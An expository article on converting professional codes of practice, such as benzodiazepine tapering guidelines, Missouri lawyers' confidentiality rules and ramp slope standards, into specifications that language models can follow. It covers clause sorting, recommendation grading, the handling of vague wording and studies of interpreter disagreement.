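# Turning professional codes of practice into specifications a model can follow

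## What professional codes contain and how a model can be given one

A professional code of practice is a document in which a body with authority over an occupation sets out how its members should work. Doctors have clinical guidelines, lawyers have rules of conduct, and engineers have technical standards. Many of these professionals now use assistants built on large language models, programs that write text from patterns they learned in training. Developers did not tune those models against professional codes, which can cause problems. *TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on codes of ethics, describes a notary who asks an assistant to word a provision of a deed. The assistant produces fluent, harmless-looking text that conflicts with a clause of the notaries' own code, and the notary cannot easily see the conflict.

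For a model to follow such a code, someone has to turn prose written for trained people into a specification, an account of the model's behaviour precise enough that a reader can check an answer against it, and then find a way to get the specification into the system. How hard this is depends a good deal on the kind of document they start from.

### Three kinds of document

A clinical practice guideline is a professional body's advice on what to do for patients in specific circumstances. Brunner, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote one for ten American medical and professional societies, the *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering*. Doctors prescribe benzodiazepines for conditions including anxiety, insomnia and seizures, and patients who have become dependent on them cannot safely stop all at once. Under Recommendation 27, clinicians "should generally taper" the drug in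 older adults "unless there are compelling reasons for continuation".

A code of ethics states the duties that members of a profession owe in every case. Under Rule 4-1.6 of the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1985), for example, a lawyer "shall not reveal" information about a client's case unless the client has knowingly agreed, the work itself implies permission, or the disclosure is on a list of permitted ones. That list includes disclosures to prevent a death that is reasonably certain to occur.

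An engineering standard specifies the properties an object must have. Section 405.2 of the American accessibility standards, as printed in Corada's *2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design Pocket Guide*, reads, "Ramp runs shall have a running slope not steeper than 1:12." This means a ramp may rise at most one inch for every twelve inches of length. Existing buildings that lack the space may have ramps as steep as 1:10 if the rise is at most six inches, or 1:8 if it is at most three inches. The U.S. Access Board's *Ramps and Curb Ramps*, an official guide to the same standards, gives matching slope limits for alterations.

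Anyone with a level and a tape measure can check the ramp, but checking the lawyer's conduct requires knowing what the client agreed to and what the lawyer believed at the time. A doctor may depart from the guideline for good reason and still be practising well. Brunner and colleagues insist that their recommendations are neither law nor a replacement for clinical judgment. They have in mind the 2016 opioid guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which some prescribers misapplied by cutting patients off from pain medication abruptly, with no plan for tapering. A model that treated every recommendation as a command could make the same mistake in a great many conversations.

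### The parts of a clause

For their test, Anichkov and colleagues accepted a code only if they could separate it into clauses with an actor, an action, conditions and exceptions. It helps to add a fifth part, the force of the clause, which is how strongly it binds. The three examples come apart like this:

| Part | Benzodiazepine guideline | Missouri lawyers' rule | Ramp standard |
|---|---|---|---|
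| Actor | Clinicians | A lawyer | Nobody named; in practice the designer or builder |
| Action | Taper the drug | Reveal client information | Keep the slope to 1:12 or gentler |
| Conditions | The patient is an older adult | The information relates to representing the client | The surface is a ramp run |
| Exceptions | "Compelling reasons" to continue | Consent, implied permission, a list of disclosures | Existing sites short of space, within set limits |
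| Force | "should generally" | "shall not" | "shall" |

The exceptions differ most. The ramp exceptions are nearly all numbers, though someone still has to judge whether space is really short. The Missouri court listed its exceptions, but several depend on what the lawyer "reasonably believes necessary". The guideline has an open-ended exception for compelling reasons, which the clause itself doesn't list.

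Parts of a clause may also be elsewhere in the document or in a different one. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidelines for England and Wales. Under its guidance for committees, *Interpreting the evidence and writing the guideline*, most recommendations begin with a verb such as "offer" or "measure" and omit the actor. Committees also normally leave out doses and contraindications, because NICE expects prescribers to look them up in the British National Formulary, a separate reference book. A model given only the guideline therefore lacks information that human readers have to hand.

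Recommendation 27 has the same problem on a smaller scale. Other parts of the guideline define older adults as those 65 or over, exclude groups such as patients who take the drug irregularly or for less than two weeks, and warn against stopping abruptly (Recommendation 2). Anyone who copied only Recommendation 27 into a model's instructions would lose all of this.

People who convert guidelines in practice look for much the same parts. In *MedGuideX*, a project to train a medical model on guidelines, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the target population, the clinical condition, the recommended action, any exceptions and the grade of the evidence. They discarded anything they could not write as a condition followed by an action.

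### Force, strength and certainty

Writers of codes use verbs to show how binding an instruction is, but the conventions vary by type of document. NICE reserves "must" for legal duties and for cases where ignoring the recommendation would have serious consequences. It uses "offer" or "advise" for a strong recommendation and "consider" for a weak one, which leaves open what a reader has to do to have considered something. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), in *KANBrief 2/15*, explain that in technical standards "shall" marks a requirement that permits no deviation, while "should" recommends one possibility among several. Brunner and colleagues, however, use "clinicians should" for their strong recommendations. "Should" therefore marks the weaker kind of instruction in a standard and the stronger kind in a clinical guideline, and a model that works with both needs someone to tell it which convention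 applies.

Clinical guidelines also usually come with explicit grades. Many panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international working group has been developing since 2000. Under GRADE, a panel makes two separate judgments.

The certainty of the evidence is how much the panel trusts the estimated effect of a treatment. *The European Multidisciplinary Evidence‐Based Guideline on Pancreatic Cancer* defines four levels, from "high", where the true effect lies close to the estimate, to "very low", where it is likely to be substantially different. The strength of a recommendation depends on how clearly the benefits of following it outweigh the harms and burdens, given what patients care about. A recommendation is either strong or conditional, and "weak" is an older word for conditional.

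The strength of a recommendation depends on more than the quality of the evidence. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from lung cancer. For certain tumours that surgeons cannot remove, high-quality trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months on average. The chemotherapy also brings harms and burdens. Some patients would want those extra months and others would not, so a panel may recommend the combination only weakly.

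Panels also make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence, though this is more contested. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) advises panels to make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate, and conditional ones when it is low, except in special circumstances. Recommendation 2 of the benzodiazepine guideline is strong despite low-certainty evidence. That looks defensible, since sudden withdrawal can cause life-threatening seizures and a taper avoids most of the danger. But most of the guideline's other recommendations rest on the committee's consensus because studies are lacking, and the committee graded most of those strong too. A reader who sees only the word "strong" would not know how little research supports them.

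The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* includes a table of what these grades mean for different readers. Almost all informed patients would follow a strong recommendation, and policymakers can adopt it in most situations. With a conditional recommendation, a substantial number of informed patients would choose otherwise, and the clinician should take time to help each patient decide. Someone who writes instructions for a model is in much the same position as a policymaker, because one instruction reaches every patient. A strong recommendation can reasonably become the model's default, while a conditional one makes more sense as an instruction to lay out the options and ask what the patient prefers.

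A recommendation's verb does not always match its grade, even within one document. Brunner and colleagues state that "should" marks a strong recommendation and "can consider" a conditional one. Yet their Recommendation 15, that clinicians "should avoid" general anaesthetics for tapering, is graded conditional, and Recommendation 13a, that phenobarbital "can be considered" in hospital, is graded strong. When converting a guideline, it is therefore better to copy the printed grade along with the sentence than to infer it from the verb.

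### Guidelines as programs before language models

People have tried for decades to make guidelines run on computers. The idea appeals because a clause can already be almost a program. NICE, for example, recommends considering an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 and over who have weight loss and any of seven other problems, among them back pain, nausea and new-onset diabetes. Applying that clause means comparing an age, looking up a symptom and checking that at least one item in a list is true. Researchers designed special languages for this kind of logic, including Arden Syntax, which makes each medical decision a separate module; GLIF, which represents a guideline as a flowchart; and PROforma, which breaks a guideline into tasks such as decisions and actions. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) write in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* that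 all of these languages require extensive manual engineering. Someone who understands both the medicine and the formal language has to read each recommendation, decide what every term corresponds to in a patient's record, and write and test the condition. When the guideline changes, some of that work has to be redone. Projects have typically covered single diseases and have not scaled, and NICE still publishes its guidelines as ordinary prose.

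### Five ways to give a model the code

Language models can read a professional code as written. To give a model the code, a developer can change the text the model reads, the program around it, or its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

The simplest way to give a model a professional code is to put it in the system prompt, the instructions that the developer deploying the model places before every conversation. The developer can include the whole code or a rewritten selection, and the model reads it with each request. The model itself does not change, so the code stops having an effect when the prompt is removed.

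Retrieval also changes the model's input, but differently for each request. A search program looks for relevant passages in a store of guideline documents and adds them to the input. This suits collections far too long for a prompt. However, if the search misses a clause, that clause won't affect the answer unless the model learned it in training.

With executable rules, developers change the program around the model. Gupta and colleagues had a language model translate guideline clauses into logical rules and a patient's notes into facts. A logic solver, which is conventional software, then derived recommendations from the rules and facts. The model can still misread the notes or mistranslate a clause, but a doctor can trace each recommendation to the rule that produced it.

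A constitution is a document of principles that a model is trained on or uses to criticise answers. In Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues published in 2022, a model compares two answers using a randomly chosen principle, and its preferences become training data, so the weights change. In Statutory AI, by Delage and colleagues (2026), a model criticises its own answer against relevant articles of a penal code and then revises it. If that loop runs each time a user asks something, it can be built into the surrounding program without changing the weights. Anichkov and colleagues also point out that developers write the principles for Constitutional AI themselves, whereas a penal code comes from outside the field. A professional code also comes from outside the field.

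The last route is fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights. Shen and colleagues turned guideline recommendations into small functions that take the facts about a patient and return the prescribed action, then ran them on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. They trained a model to imitate worked solutions, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. A model trained this way can answer without being given the guideline text, but it has to be trained again when the guideline is revised. The routes can also be combined, as they were here, where Shen and colleagues wrote executable rules in order to fine-tune.

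### Knowing a clause, citing it and acting on it

Developers want any of these methods to produce adherence, meaning that the model does what the clause prescribes in the case at hand. Adherence is easily confused with the ability to recall a clause or cite its source. If a doctor asks whether older adults should stay on benzodiazepines and the model answers that clinicians should generally taper them, it has recalled the clause. If it can also name the guideline that the advice comes from, it can cite the clause, and the doctor can check it. But suppose the doctor asks only for a routine renewal letter for a 78-year-old woman who has taken lorazepam, a benzodiazepine, every day for ten years. To adhere to the clause, the model has to bring up tapering even though the doctor didn't mention it.

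Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested separately whether models recognise clinical recommendations and whether they follow them. They wrote a conversation around each of 32,155 recommendations. In one task, a model had to recognise the recommendation in the conversation and give the title of the guideline. In the other, it had to continue the conversation, and the researchers scored whether it did what the recommendation prescribes. The eight models, all released between April 2024 and August 2025, recognised 71 to 90% of the recommendations and gave the correct guideline title 4 to 30% of the time. They followed only 22 to 63% of the recommendations.

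The conversion methods do not support the three abilities equally. Retrieval makes citing easy because a passage can come with its source, but the model still has to apply what it reads. A fine-tuned model might act correctly but be unable to name the guideline behind its answer. Acting on a clause in a code of ethics often means declining to write something or writing it differently. A model that can recite the psychologists' code may still breach it by drafting the letter to parents that a school psychologist asks for.

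## Sorting out which clauses can become instructions

Many sentences in a professional code can't become instructions to a model, so the first step is to read the code clause by clause and decide what each clause could become.

Sorting the clauses first can make the rules a language model writes more accurate. Nair and Anish (2026), in *From Regulation to Requirements*, tested this by turning two European laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act, into software requirements. In the full version, a model first picked out the clauses that required something of a software system, then wrote requirements from those clauses alone. In the short version, the model was given every clause and had to decide whether to write anything. Without the sorting step, the correctness of the requirements fell by about one point on a five-point scale, from 3.8 to 2.8 for the GDPR and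 from 3.6 to 2.6 for the AI Act. The scores came from a second model, whose scores had closely tracked human ratings on the full version. Part of the drop presumably comes from requirements the model invented for clauses that required nothing of software.

### A procedure for sorting

The reader must first decide what counts as one clause. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) converted policy documents into machine-readable rules and tried several units of text. Whole paragraphs worked best, while single sentences gave incomplete rules because the qualifiers were often in the sentence before or after. Nair and Anish similarly kept lettered sub-points attached to their parent paragraph because such points usually list conditions and exceptions.

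The reader can then put four questions to each clause.

1. Does it require, forbid or permit anything? Definitions, preambles and statements of purpose do not, so they contain no norm. They are still worth keeping, because a definition belongs beside every clause that uses the term.
2. Could a piece of writing breach it? People breach some duties only by what they do or fail to do, such as sending a notice late. A model can remind someone of a duty like that, but the check belongs in other software or in the office's records.
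3. Can the reader say what would satisfy it? If the clause depends on a value word such as "appropriate" and gives no further content, someone has to settle the meaning first or leave the decision to a person.
4. Does it apply only in some circumstances, or have exceptions? If so, it is a conditional action and becomes an "if" instruction with the exceptions attached. A prohibition with no conditions or exceptions can go to the model as it stands.

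Six real clauses show how this works. Four are from *Consensus Guidelines for Diagnosis and Management of Pyruvate Dehydrogenase Complex Deficiency*, which covers a rare genetic disorder that doctors treat with a ketogenic diet (very high in fat and low in carbohydrate). The other two are a GDPR article and the ramp standard from the previous section.

| Clause | Content | Outcome | What it can become |
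|---|---|---|---|
| Diet guideline, M57 | There is "no specific target ketone level" | No norm | Background, so that the model does not make up a number |
| GDPR, Article 65(5) | The chair of the European data protection board must notify national authorities of certain decisions "without undue delay" | Duty that text alone cannot breach | A reminder, or a deadline in the office's software |
| Diet guideline, M56 | The patient's "overall clinical condition" should decide whether the diet goes in by mouth, by tube or into a vein | Value word without stateable content | Nothing until a clinician says which findings point to which route |
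| Diet guideline, M58 | Start the diet as soon as feasible after genetic confirmation, at any age | Conditional action | "If the diagnosis is confirmed, advise starting" |
| Ramp standard, 405.2 | Slope no steeper than 1:12, with exceptions for cramped existing sites | Conditional action | A numerical check with the exceptions built in |
| Diet guideline, M59 | Do not delay the diet in order to try thiamine first | Unconditional prohibition | A flat instruction |

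A clause's verb is a poor guide to what kind of instruction, if any, the clause can become. The Missouri rule says a lawyer "shall not reveal" client information, but despite that wording it is conditional, because it lists permitted disclosures. Article 1(3) of the GDPR also uses "shall", in a sentence about the free movement of personal data within the Union. The model that Nair and Anish used classified it as a software requirement, whereas their human annotator had read it as a principle of legislation.

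Other clauses can become instructions only in part. Article 17(1) of the GDPR gives people the right to have an organisation erase their data. The erasure happens in a database, and a letter can neither carry it out nor prevent it. But if a model drafts a letter refusing a valid request, the letter conflicts with the article.

### How much of a code of ethics survives

Anichkov and colleagues had a reader sort 745 clauses from professional codes by hand while preparing their test of models. A text could breach 155 of them, or 20.8%. Another 34.2% contained no norm, and 14.5% were evaluative but had no content that the reader could state. The researchers give no breakdown of the remaining 30.5%. It presumably includes duties that people breach only by acting, but the researchers did not measure how common those are and decline to assume that they are few. The 20.8% is generous, because the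 reader counted a clause if some breach of it could appear in writing, even if not every breach would.

A second reader labelled a sample of 180 clauses, 162 of them without seeing the first reader's labels. On those 162, the two agreed 87.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.643. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that copes better when one label is much more common than the others, was 0.811. This is decent agreement, but two careful people would still sort about one clause in eight differently, so a second reader is worth having when converting a code for real use.

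For the test itself, an automatic filter processed all 1,898 clauses of the fifteen codes that the researchers had chosen. It kept 395.

| Reason for exclusion | Clauses |
|---|---|
| Neither prescribes nor forbids anything | 475 |
| Removed in a structural sweep, before the model scored the clause | 377 |
| Definition | 289 |
| Ambiguous | 187 |
| Not concrete enough | 154 |
| The model's verdict was unreadable | 21 |

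The 395 clauses that passed the filter also make up 20.8% of the total, but the filter applied stricter criteria than the hand reading, so the match may well be a coincidence. The 21 unreadable verdicts were a fault of that run, and some of those clauses might pass on a second attempt. Another 341 clauses (187 plus 154) failed because of their wording, nearly as many as the filter kept. Some of them could have become instructions with clearer drafting.

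### Clear duties that no text can breach

A test like this one excludes both clauses that a text cannot breach and clauses that are too vague, but the two kinds need different treatment. If legislators replaced "without undue delay" in Article 65(5) with "within 24 hours", the duty would be definite, but a model drafting the notice still could not breach it, because the breach would be someone sending the notice late. The clause about feeding routes is too vague. A treatment plan could go against it, but a reader cannot tell whether one does without knowing which findings call for which route.

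The first group seems large, at least in rules about technology. Datla and colleagues extracted 427 distinct rules from laws, government frameworks and company standards, and had a language model judge whether each one allowed a definite pass or fail. The model judged 58.8% testable, about 250 rules, but marked only 50 as checkable from a system's inputs and outputs. For the rest, an auditor would need other evidence, such as logs, configuration settings, access records or signed statements.

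Results varied widely between documents. For Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, the model classified a third of the rules as testable and none as checkable from inputs and outputs. For the privacy rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, it classified 86% of 77 rules as testable and 31 of them as checkable that way. The higher HIPAA figures make sense because much of a privacy rule concerns what someone may disclose, and a disclosure can happen in the text of an answer.

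### What drops out of a clinical guideline

Clinical guidelines consist largely of recommended actions, so more of their content should be usable as instructions. For MedGuideX, the medical model trained on guidelines, Shen and colleagues extracted 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 documents. They dropped 827 that lacked a concrete condition and action and 127 near-duplicates, which left 3,796. A language model then turned each recommendation into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. An automatic check looked for unclear conditions, branches that led nowhere and facts that the guideline did not support. Only 2,800 trees passed, and 2,793 of those became working Python functions.

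About 59% of the candidates therefore made it to the end. Turning finished trees into code lost only seven, so nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from prose to a complete set of conditions. However, the 59% probably overstates the process's success, because many recommendations were excluded before the count. Shen and colleagues split each document into at most four chunks and took at most two recommendations from each, so a guideline with 36 recommendations could contribute no more than eight.

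The checks were also automatic, and a wrong function can pass them. Under one guideline on children's urine samples, doctors should use a catheter if they cannot reliably get a clean sample without one. The function for that recommendation could prescribe collection with and without a catheter at once, because the conversion had not given the exception priority over the general rule.

The more worrying loss is of soft, permissive clauses, which are the hardest to convert and are often where the panel left room for the individual patient. In the diet guideline, M58 and M59 convert easily. A model given only those two would urge the diet on every patient as soon as possible and never advise waiting for thiamine. It would lack M56, which lets the route depend on the patient's condition. It might also lack M55, which lets doctors consider a modified diet for patients who have milder disease or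 trouble tolerating the classical one. A model trained or instructed on what remains could be stricter than the panel intended.

Some professions' codes of ethics can yield very few clauses that work as instructions. Anichkov and colleagues collected 53 codes and found 44 eligible, but they used only the fifteen whose clauses were expected to yield at least twenty test requests. Even among those, the pharmaceutical companies' code supplied 81 usable clauses, the journalists' code five and the code for private pension fund employees three. A claim that a model follows "the convertible clauses" of the journalists' code may therefore refer to only five clauses.

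The model that Nair and Anish used for sorting erred mostly by keeping too much. It wrongly included 61 of the GDPR's 398 clauses and 113 of the AI Act's 574, but rarely missed one that mattered. Wrongly including a clause is better than missing one, because a later reader can strike out a surplus rule but will not notice a missing one. An easy precaution against such omissions is to list every rejected clause with the reason for its rejection.

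### GLIA, a checklist for guideline authors

*The GuideLine Implementability Appraisal (GLIA)* (Shiffman, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) provides a checklist that guideline authors can use to find these problems in their own drafts. It has 31 questions in ten groups. Seven questions concern the guideline as a whole, twenty apply to each recommendation, and four optional ones cover use in a computer system. Reviewers answer yes, no, unsure or not applicable. They record each "no" as a barrier and can suggest a remedy beside it. The developers tried a total score early on but dropped it because the questions were not equally important.

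Shiffman and colleagues treat two of the groups, decidability and executability, as critical. A recommendation is decidable if a reader can tell when to follow it, and executable if the reader can tell what to do. These correspond to the condition and the action of a clause. If a recommendation fails on either, they argue, different people will put it into practice differently.

Reviewers tried the checklist on a draft guideline about fluid in children's middle ears. The draft asked doctors to record certain findings at the "initial assessment". When a doctor sees a child regularly, it is hard to say which visit is the initial one, and elsewhere the draft asked for the same findings at every visit. The final version asks doctors to record them "at each assessment". The reviewers also objected to "when necessary" and "individualized management", and both were clarified.

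Even a well-made guideline can do badly on this checklist. Van Dijk, Nelen and colleagues (2011), in *The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology guideline*, asked ten experts to apply it to 36 recommendations from the society's guideline on endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. They chose this guideline because it had scored highest for quality among those the society had published. Two recommendations were straightforward to implement, 29 had at least one barrier, and five were statements with no condition or action. Van Dijk and colleagues advise guideline writers to turn such statements into recommendations where possible and otherwise to keep the information by moving it into the supporting text.

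Six recommendations there had unclear actions, with phrases such as "consideration should be given", while only two had unclear conditions. *Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* evaluated eight World Health Organization recommendations and found a smaller difference in the same direction. Five passed on decidability, four on executability and three on both.

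Someone converting a guideline for a model does not need all 31 questions. For instance, whether a hospital owns an MRI scanner matters more for whether doctors can follow the advice than for whether a model can state it. A shorter list would also save time. The endometriosis reviewers found the work boring and spent about ten minutes on each recommendation. At that pace, one person would need more than 300 hours to review the 1,898 clauses that Anichkov and colleagues put through their filter.

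The evidence for the checklist is thin. Its ratings matched an expert panel's ranking of three recommendations, but the developers did the rating themselves. When they published it, they had not yet tested whether different reviewers agree or whether the ratings predict what doctors do. The evidence that wording matters is better. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study in which Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. The vague ones may have been harder to follow for other reasons too. But in an experiment with written cases of back pain, doctors ordered more of the appropriate nerve and muscle tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, when their guideline was specific.

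## Making vague wording definite enough to apply

Anichkov and colleagues used a filter that rejected about a tenth of all clauses as ambiguous. Rewriting can often fix such a clause, but the right fix depends on what is unclear, and sometimes the drafters had a good reason to leave it vague.

### Four kinds of unclear wording

A term is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. Yu, Pacheco and colleagues (2022), in *Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness*, studied written definitions hospitals use to find patients with a particular condition in their records. They collected the questions that came up when other hospitals turned these definitions into code. One person asked whether "critical care" meant the emergency department, intensive care or some kind of cardiac unit. Any of these readings would work, so picking one and writing it down resolves the ambiguity.

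A vague term has one meaning but no clear boundary. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give the example of "tall", which everyone understands although there is no height at which a person becomes tall. Drug labels have the same problem when they warn against use in patients with "impaired renal function" without giving a cut-off. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* counts a warning as clear only if nearly all prescribers would reach the same conclusion about the same patient. "Liver disease" fails this test because it covers many diagnoses, only some of which make the drug risky. The legal writer Bryan Garner points out that "reasonable" is also vague rather than ambiguous. A dictionary won't help here, because readers already agree on what the word means but disagree about which cases it covers.

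An underspecified clause lacks a detail the reader needs, and the fix is to add it. Yu and colleagues cite a request for "patients that are 40 years of age or older", which could mean 40 at diagnosis, at the first visit or today. In the 20 definitions they analysed most closely, 253 of 481 comments asked for clarification, and these raised 304 separate problems. Forty-seven concerned missing attributes of a variable, such as which type of bilirubin test to collect, and 22 concerned a missing point in time. Only one concerned a word like "severe" or "chronic". Guidelines written for doctors probably contain more such words, since the people who wrote these definitions knew programmers would have to implement them.

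Clauses conflict when they prescribe different things for the same case. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) examines 64 requirements for a dialysis machine. One sets a threshold for detecting air at flow rates of 0 to 200 millilitres a minute, and another sets one for 200 to 400, so both apply at exactly 200. Changing an endpoint fixes that, but when duties in a code of ethics conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority. The Missouri court did this for lawyers by making an exception to confidentiality for preventing a death.

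### How readers understand the same words

Guidelines use vague verbs to show how binding their recommendations are. Researchers asked all 1,332 people registered for a 2008 American conference on healthcare quality how much obligation guideline authors intend when they use each of twelve common terms, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the 445 who replied, "must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only five points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The other terms fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges. Of those who replied, 30% provided healthcare and 57% had helped to develop guidelines, so even people who write recommendations don't agree on how binding their verbs are.

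*Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, adds to the evidence that wording alone cannot convey how often doctors should act on a weak recommendation. Summary recommendations and terms that only sound quantitative were associated with intentions to treat too many patients or too few. The paper suggests describing the kinds of patient most likely to benefit. For a model, this means that "must" can stay as it is, but a clause with "should" or "may" needs an added sentence about what to do.

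### Finding the unclear clauses

Someone converting a code can easily miss unclear wording. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* describes "unconscious disambiguation", in which a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind and never notices the others. Yu and colleagues found an example in a definition that did not specify whether it needed all of a patient's body mass index values or only those from a certain time. The people who first validated it missed the ambiguity, and others raised it only later.

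Having several readers apply a clause to the same cases is a better test of its clarity than asking one reader whether it is clear. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to score a policy's ambiguity. Each rater answers whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and the two answers are averaged into one verdict between 0 and 1. If x is the average verdict across all raters, the disagreement on that case is 4x(1 − x). This is 0 when all raters give the same definite answer, 0.36 when they split nine to one, and 1 when they split evenly. The policy's score is the average disagreement over all the cases.

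Dong and colleagues also had language models invent the cases and act as the raters. They compared the simulated scores with human judgments in only one field, university rules on speech, where the two correlated substantially. They then wrote some policies that sounded decisive but caused disagreement, and others that sounded vague but produced agreement. The case-based score distinguished the two kinds of policy, while a model asked only to rate each text's ambiguity did not.

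When nobody finds the gaps in an engineering standard, implementations of it can behave differently. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model search 36 procedures in mobile network standards for situations where the text gave no next step or allowed more than one. Experts accepted 185 of its 197 findings. In tests, 60 of them made two existing implementations of the standards behave differently. The search needed structure, since fewer than half of the findings survived inspection when strong models searched without it.

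### Why authors leave wording open

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, settles the answer before a case arises. A standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care, leaves the answer to the person facing the case, who can consider things the drafters didn't foresee. This is why some drafters defend vagueness but condemn other kinds of unclear wording. *Sources of Uncertainty in Contract Language* lists six kinds, including ambiguity and conflict. It treats all but vagueness as harmful, and calls vagueness "an essential drafting tool, when used with restraint".

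Vague wording can also make people pay attention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe an argument by the legal philosopher Seana Shiffrin about streets where planners have removed markings and signals. There is evidence that drivers on these streets slow down and have fewer accidents because they have to watch the people around them. A vague clause may do something similar for a doctor, who has to examine the patient to apply it, but a model usually has only what the user has typed.

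A precise number can be worse than a vague word if nothing supports it. *Practice guidelines and clinical risk assessment models* (Sepehrvand, Ghaderi Pakdel and colleagues, 2011) lists arbitrary cut-offs among the shortcomings of clinical guidelines, because doctors in practice reason by degrees. The benzodiazepine guideline sets the start of older age at 65. A doctor will see that a frail 64-year-old who keeps falling may have more reason to taper than a fit 66-year-old, but a program that only compares ages can't detect this.

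Another defence of vague wording is that it helps a committee to agree, since each member can read the text in their own way. Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not win broader support. The ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. A committee that negotiates a text line by line may behave differently, but the claim that vague wording helps it agree, though plausible, still needs better evidence.

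### A model settles the meaning anyway

The case for standards assumes that a competent person will use judgment in applying them. If a developer copies "reasonable care" into a model's instructions, the model has to act on some reading of it, and the user may never learn which. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse" and see three differences from the way people routinely settle open terms. One model applies its reading to a vast number of requests. Users tend to take its answer as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague's opinion. And a court or medical body, unlike a model, settles a meaning by a known procedure, and others can trace and contest its reasons.

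Different systems interpret the same wording differently. Dong and colleagues cite work by Clifford and colleagues in which different interpreters of one set of principles agreed only 73% of the time. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that such disagreement is unavoidable because a general principle cannot determine how it should be applied. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) accepts that someone must exercise discretion but objects that the people who label training data currently do so unchecked. It calls for documented reasons and human review.

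This reply seems right to me as far as models acting alone are concerned, and it changes how much to settle in advance.

It is worth making more of a code's wording definite for a model than for human readers, because a model may apply a threshold thousands of times after a committee has agreed on it once. Wording can stay open where an identifiable professional will make the decision and be accountable for it.

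### Measuring and reducing disagreement

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of getting interpreters to agree, both borrowed from law. Legislators and agencies can rewrite an unclear rule, and courts can limit how judges read it.

They measured disagreement with entropy. Several interpreters each decide whether a chatbot's answer complies with a rule. If a share p of them say yes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five interpreters, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

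The rules were 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, reworded as commands beginning "Your response must". The test cases were 5,000 real conversations between people and chatbots from the WildChat collection.

The reading experiment used five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to interpret the rules. Without guidance, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. The models also tended to read rules broadly, though this varied by rule, so leaving out guidance did not make them neutral.

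He et al. took the five rules with the most disagreement and gave the models one of twelve reading strategies, adapted from principles that American judges use. The "Narrow" strategy was to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and the "Broad" strategy was to serve the rule's purpose. "Negative Implication" meant treating anything missing from a list as deliberately left out.

| What the answer must do | Entropy without guidance | Lowest entropy with a strategy | Strategy |
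|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | Negative Implication |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Surplus Meaning (every word counts) |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Negative Implication |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Broad or Harmonization (make the parts compatible) |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | Harmonization |

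The best strategy cut disagreement by a quarter to a third, but no strategy was best for every rule. The "broad" strategy reduced disagreement about assumptions about the user but slightly increased it about human control. Anyone using this method would have to test strategies clause by clause, and much disagreement would remain.

The rewriting experiment used five other rules and a different panel, in which one Qwen model judged each answer twelve times, once under each strategy. He and colleagues tried two ways of guiding a smaller model to rewrite the rules. In the first, they showed it three hard conversations, had it write ten versions per round and kept the version with the least disagreement. In the second, they trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement and a smaller reward for staying close to the original text.

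| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
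| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement fell by 72 to 95%. This does not show that rewriting works better than guiding the reader, because the rules and the interpreters were different, and twelve prompts to one model are probably easier to reconcile than five separate models.

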